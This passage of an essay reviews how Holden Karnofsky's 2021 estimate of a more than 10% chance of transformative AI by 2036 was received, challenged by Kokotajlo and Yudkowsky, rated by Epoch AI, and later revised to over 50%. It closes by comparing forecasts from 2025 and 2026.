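Karnofsky lists no review of the combined estimate. An economist could judge whether growth theory allows explosive growth, and a neuroscientist could judge an estimate of the brain's computing power, without having a view on whether the evidence together supports a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Karnofsky relied on whoever chose to respond after the posts were published to assess that overall claim.

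### Too high, or about right

Most of the detailed argument about the figure seems to have taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites whose users already took the subject seriously. It was therefore only a partial test of Cunningham's Law, the idea that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. Much of the argument also concerned a single input, Cotra's report. In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on that report and Yudkowsky's attack on it, Alexander remarks that several people, including Karnofsky, had already summarised the report.

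One critic of short timelines addressed the forecast itself in a 2022 forum discussion, soon after Google announced its language model PaLM, and strongly disagreed that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. PaLM suggested faster progress in language, but the critic doubted that this would carry over to the many areas where data is sparse. The critic had also never met anyone outside effective altruism who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades.

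The same critic nonetheless called Karnofsky's probabilities reasonable, if a bit early, and later described them as the most reasonable "consensus" on the topic. These positions are compatible, because if a 10% chance by 2036 is spread evenly over the period, only about 7% falls within ten years of that discussion. But the endorsement is weak evidence, because the critic compared Karnofsky's dates with other people's and did not examine how he reached them. One of those comparisons was with the survey by Grace and colleagues, which Karnofsky had already used as an input.

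Another forum writer had hesitated to adopt views as worrying as those at Open Philanthropy. After AI made a breakthrough on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, the writer moved to about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Of the readers who found the estimate about right, Grilo and Holm came closest to checking how it combined its inputs, by trying to reproduce that step in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

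Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in prediction contests, also seem to have been sceptical. In December 2025, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) invited people who had worked at or near Open Philanthropy to correct its account of what the organisation had believed. One participant recalled that in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost \$35 million in 2024, \$100 million in 2030 and \$300 million in 2050. Bio Anchors had predicted runs costing \$1 billion by 2025.

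Anyone who believed the superforecasters' spending figures would have had good reason to reject Bio Anchors, and the 2036 claim with it, though the superforecasters were not answering Karnofsky. The participant concludes that they, like most of the world, greatly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s. Karnofsky had argued that building AI does not make people good at forecasting it, and these predictions suggest that a good record at forecasting other things isn't enough either.

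Open Philanthropy also offered prizes for essays that challenged its views on AI. Yudkowsky says all of the money went to entries arguing for later dates and lower risk, and he sees this as a cautious institution rewarding disagreement it found comfortable. Another participant replies that Open Philanthropy ran the contest only because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, had started it and then collapsed. This participant also had the impression that the staff were not excited by the entries. Paying for such essays was at least consistent with Karnofsky's stated wish to find the flaw in his own argument.

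### Too low, or too cautious

A reader commenting on Karnofsky's post about biological anchors was surprised that he described lowering his estimate as erring on the "conservative" side. The reader expected a conservative assumption to mean an earlier date, since people would have less time to prepare if AI came early. Both uses of the word make sense. Karnofsky was being careful not to believe something extraordinary on weak evidence, while the reader wanted to be careful about the danger. Because Karnofsky had lowered his estimate for that reason, it isn't a cautious number for someone planning for the danger.

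Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made the most direct challenge to the 2036 figure. In November 2021, the day after Karnofsky published his post about bounding AI timelines, Kokotajlo commented that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a "point of no return" by 2036. He expected transformative AI to follow within five years of that point. On Karnofsky's usual scale, being mildly surprised if something does not happen means giving it a probability of 60–65%.

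Karnofsky had written that every case for 2036 required several uncertain developments all to happen. Kokotajlo thought the case against 2036 was the one that required this. For 2036 to pass safely, he argued, every task that could bring about the point of no return would have to require training on long attempts. Researchers would also have to be unable to reach human level on any of these tasks by training on easier ones or by splitting them into short steps. They would have to find no method that learned from less data. And brain-sized networks that beat people at every short task with enough data would have to be unable to speed up AI research much.

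Several possible routes raise the probability only if they can succeed or fail separately. Take five routes with a 10% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If all five depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether deep learning can produce general reasoning, the chance stays near 10%. (The numbers are invented, but they happen to span almost the whole range that Karnofsky was willing to take seriously.)

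Karnofsky answered that people could have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990 too, and asked what had changed. He granted that developers could now nearly train models as large as a brain. But GPT-3, which was within a factor of 1,000 of that size, had been out for more than a year, he said, and apparently nobody had got it to do anything much like a person doing paid work. Kokotajlo listed advances since 2006, including AlphaStar, image recognition and the scaling laws, and said that in 2006 the only route had been an unprecedented breakthrough. He conceded that he might have been just as excited in 2006 if he had been thinking about AI.

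Karnofsky's point about GPT-3 became much weaker a year later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was right to warn about people who always find reasons to expect AI soon, but Kokotajlo had interpreted the recent evidence better.

A safety researcher had the impression that Open Philanthropy expected AGI to take two or three times as long as the median safety researcher did, and suspected that funders gave far too much weight to Davidson's prior. The researcher said the prior had failed to predict AI that could pass for a person in conversation. The suspicion may have been right about some funders, but it doesn't fit Karnofsky well, because his figure for 2100 is consistent with only a small weight on the prior. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo noted that selection works in both directions, because people who expect AI soon are drawn to safety research, while people who fear sounding like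 cranks give later dates.

### Did the number help?

Yudkowsky objects instead because he thinks that saying "10% by 2036" in public did harm. In his analogy, a ship has hit an iceberg and someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats. Just as a few begin to listen, a man in an expensive suit stands up and says his expert analysis shows a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. Yudkowsky considers such statements a main way effective altruism did damage, so he does not accept it as a defence that Open Philanthropy made them.

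The analogy assumes that the ship is sinking. As one forum reader pointed out, neither AGI nor the disaster Yudkowsky predicts has happened, so nobody knows whether Open Philanthropy's probabilities were bad. The figure's effect also depends on what its readers would otherwise have believed, since it would have alarmed someone who started at 1% and reassured someone who started at 40%.

Several participants in the discussion think the claim mostly alarmed people, or at least led to action. One quotes the 2016 post, in which Karnofsky said that AI would have been a lower priority without the 10% estimate. The same participant argues that Open Philanthropy directed most of its AI safety funding at scenarios with earlier dates and higher risk than Yudkowsky attributes to it. Another credits Open Philanthropy with seeing a non-trivial chance of AGI within two decades when the great majority thought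 it was far off. Yudkowsky answers that whether the claim did any good depends on what would have happened without it, and suspects that only ChatGPT changed many minds. Nobody in the discussion offered data on how the 2036 figure affected readers.

Karnofsky's imagined sceptic worries that a small, insular group had talked itself into expecting AI soon. Yudkowsky also complains of insularity, but he thinks that Open Philanthropy's staff earnestly tried to work out the truth and drifted towards late dates because those suited their funders and friends. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Yudkowsky that the reports were a good step towards discussing the subject in detail. He agreed that it was somewhat awkward for a big funder to write them, but thought it mattered much more that someone was doing the work.

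Participants' recollections give some support to both complaints. One recalls a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. They took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly, because they thought it would convince others that AI was worth getting into without convincing them that it was dangerous. If that is accurate, outsiders were criticising published figures while some of the relevant opinions stayed private. Another participant, who worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, once asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion. The staff member declined, so that grantees would not shape their views to fit the funder's. This participant thought that some communities deferred to Open Philanthropy anyway, mainly because of its reputation for good thinking.

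The wider circle disagreed about the date, however. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, ran an exercise in which he and colleagues each drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing one another's. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and six were 2035 or earlier, so most of the group gave at least even odds of AGI by 2035. Karnofsky's figure of "more than 10%" by 2036, published four years later, would have looked restrained to people with such views.

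### Epoch AI's ratings

In 2023, Epoch AI published a review of AI forecasts that rated Karnofsky's estimate and its main inputs. Eight staff members divided weight among five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. They separately weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how much they trusted the forecasters.

| Models | Weight | Forecasts based on judgement | Weight |
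|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 0.50 | Samotsvety, a team of forecasters | 0.40 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | Metaculus | 0.23 |
| Earlier economic transitions | 0.16 | Cotra's own forecast | 0.17 |
| Past insights in AI | 0.03 | Karnofsky | 0.12 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | The 2022 expert survey | 0.08 |

The staff disagreed a good deal, giving Bio Anchors weights from 0.14 to 0.83 and Karnofsky weights from 0.02 to 0.25. On average, they ranked his two numerical reports in the same order as he did, but they trusted his overall judgement less than that of a forecasting team or a prediction website. Reports and judgements were weighted separately, so Karnofsky's average of 0.12 can't be compared with the 0.50 for Bio Anchors.

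Epoch AI's weighted average of the five models reaches a 10% chance of transformative AI in 2032, which supports the 2036 claim. Most of that support comes from Bio Anchors. Without it, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the chance is about 5% by 2030, between 6% and 7% by 2036, and 11% by 2050 (calculated from the published figures). The average of the judgement-based forecasts is much higher, at 25% by 2030. Epoch AI thought these forecasters probably drew on recent progress in AI and other information that the models leave out.

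For the review, Epoch AI needed a complete probability curve for Karnofsky, so it fitted one to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored his figure for 2036. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, more than twice the 10% threshold he had published for 2036. Epoch AI warned that the fit would miss important parts of his view. Someone who read only the summary table would think he had made a much bolder short-term forecast than he did, although "more than 10%" doesn't rule out the higher figure.

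### From ten percent to more than fifty

When Karnofsky restated the estimate in November 2021, he had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. Four years later, he wrote that he was "now at >50% by 2036, indeed by 2031 or so". The quotation comes from a reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that is evidently his, since its writer quotes the November 2021 post as his own and says he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk.

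It is hard to say how wrong he thinks he was, because the 2021 wording allows for an estimate of either 10% or 40%. Reaching 50% multiplied the odds by nine in the first case, but by only 1.5 in the second. He accepts that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He also says that very few people had published an equally specific forecast that now looks more correct, and that Kokotajlo was closer to the truth in an exchange between them, apparently the one about 2036.

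Another forum writer suggests comparing forecasters by the probability they gave for a fixed year instead of by their medians, which can make a disagreement look larger than it is. Under a standard scoring rule, a forecaster gains or loses according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If AGI arrives by 2036, someone who said 40% will beat someone who said 10% by

$$\log_2 \frac{0.40}{0.10} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

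If AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, the person who said 10% scores about 0.6 bits better. The writer considers two bits a real but not massive advantage, and still thinks it plausible that AGI won't arrive by then.

Karnofsky's main defence is that a forecaster can be wrong about dates and still make good decisions. A trader can decide whether to buy or sell a share, and how to limit the risk, without a complete probability distribution for its future price. In 2021 a 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 seemed to him plenty to justify urgent action, and higher than most people implicitly believed. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were only ten, five or three years away. Many people with the shortest timelines wanted it to fund alignment research more aggressively and do less on policy, and he still thinks following such advice would often have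 been worse.

This fits the reasons he gave in 2021, which were mostly about action. It is less useful to readers who took the figure as a forecast.

Open Philanthropy's researchers had also been moving toward earlier dates. Cotra raised her figure for 2036 to 35% in 2022. Davidson's next report, on how quickly AI might advance once it began to automate its own development, implied considerably earlier dates than Bio Anchors. He published it about two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who worked on it says the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, within months of Karnofsky's series.

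### Forecasts from late 2025 and 2026

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, and his median is 2038. A straight line between these points gives roughly 40% by the end of 2036. He also describes Kokotajlo's current forecast, which gives a 28% chance for the present US presidential term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. That adds up to 76% by January 2037.

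| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Chance by 2036 or soon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | August 2021 | AI able to bring about a qualitatively different future | More than 10% |
| Karnofsky | December 2025 | The same | More than 50% |
| Matthew Barnett | December 2025 | AI that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if used wherever profitable | Below 50% (median about 2045) |
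| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | About 40% (interpolated) |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 76% |

Ord's milestone is the closest to Karnofsky's, since both are about AI that changes the world by speeding up science. On that comparison, Ord's 2026 probability is about four times the 2021 threshold, with ten years left instead of fifteen. But his view has barely changed since the 2017 exercise, when his median for AGI was 2034. His median is now about four years later, although the 2017 and 2026 milestones are not identical.

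Kokotajlo's milestone depends only on what a system can do, so a system could reach it some time before its effects spread through the world. Barnett uses Cotra's definition from Bio Anchors, which refers to economic growth, and he thinks her original median of about 2050 is still reasonable for that definition. Their forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones and partly because they disagree about how soon capable AI would transform the economy.

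All of these forecasters are uncertain about the date. Ord's 80% range is three to 100 years, and even Kokotajlo, whose median is 2030, gives a 10% chance that his milestone is more than 25 years away.
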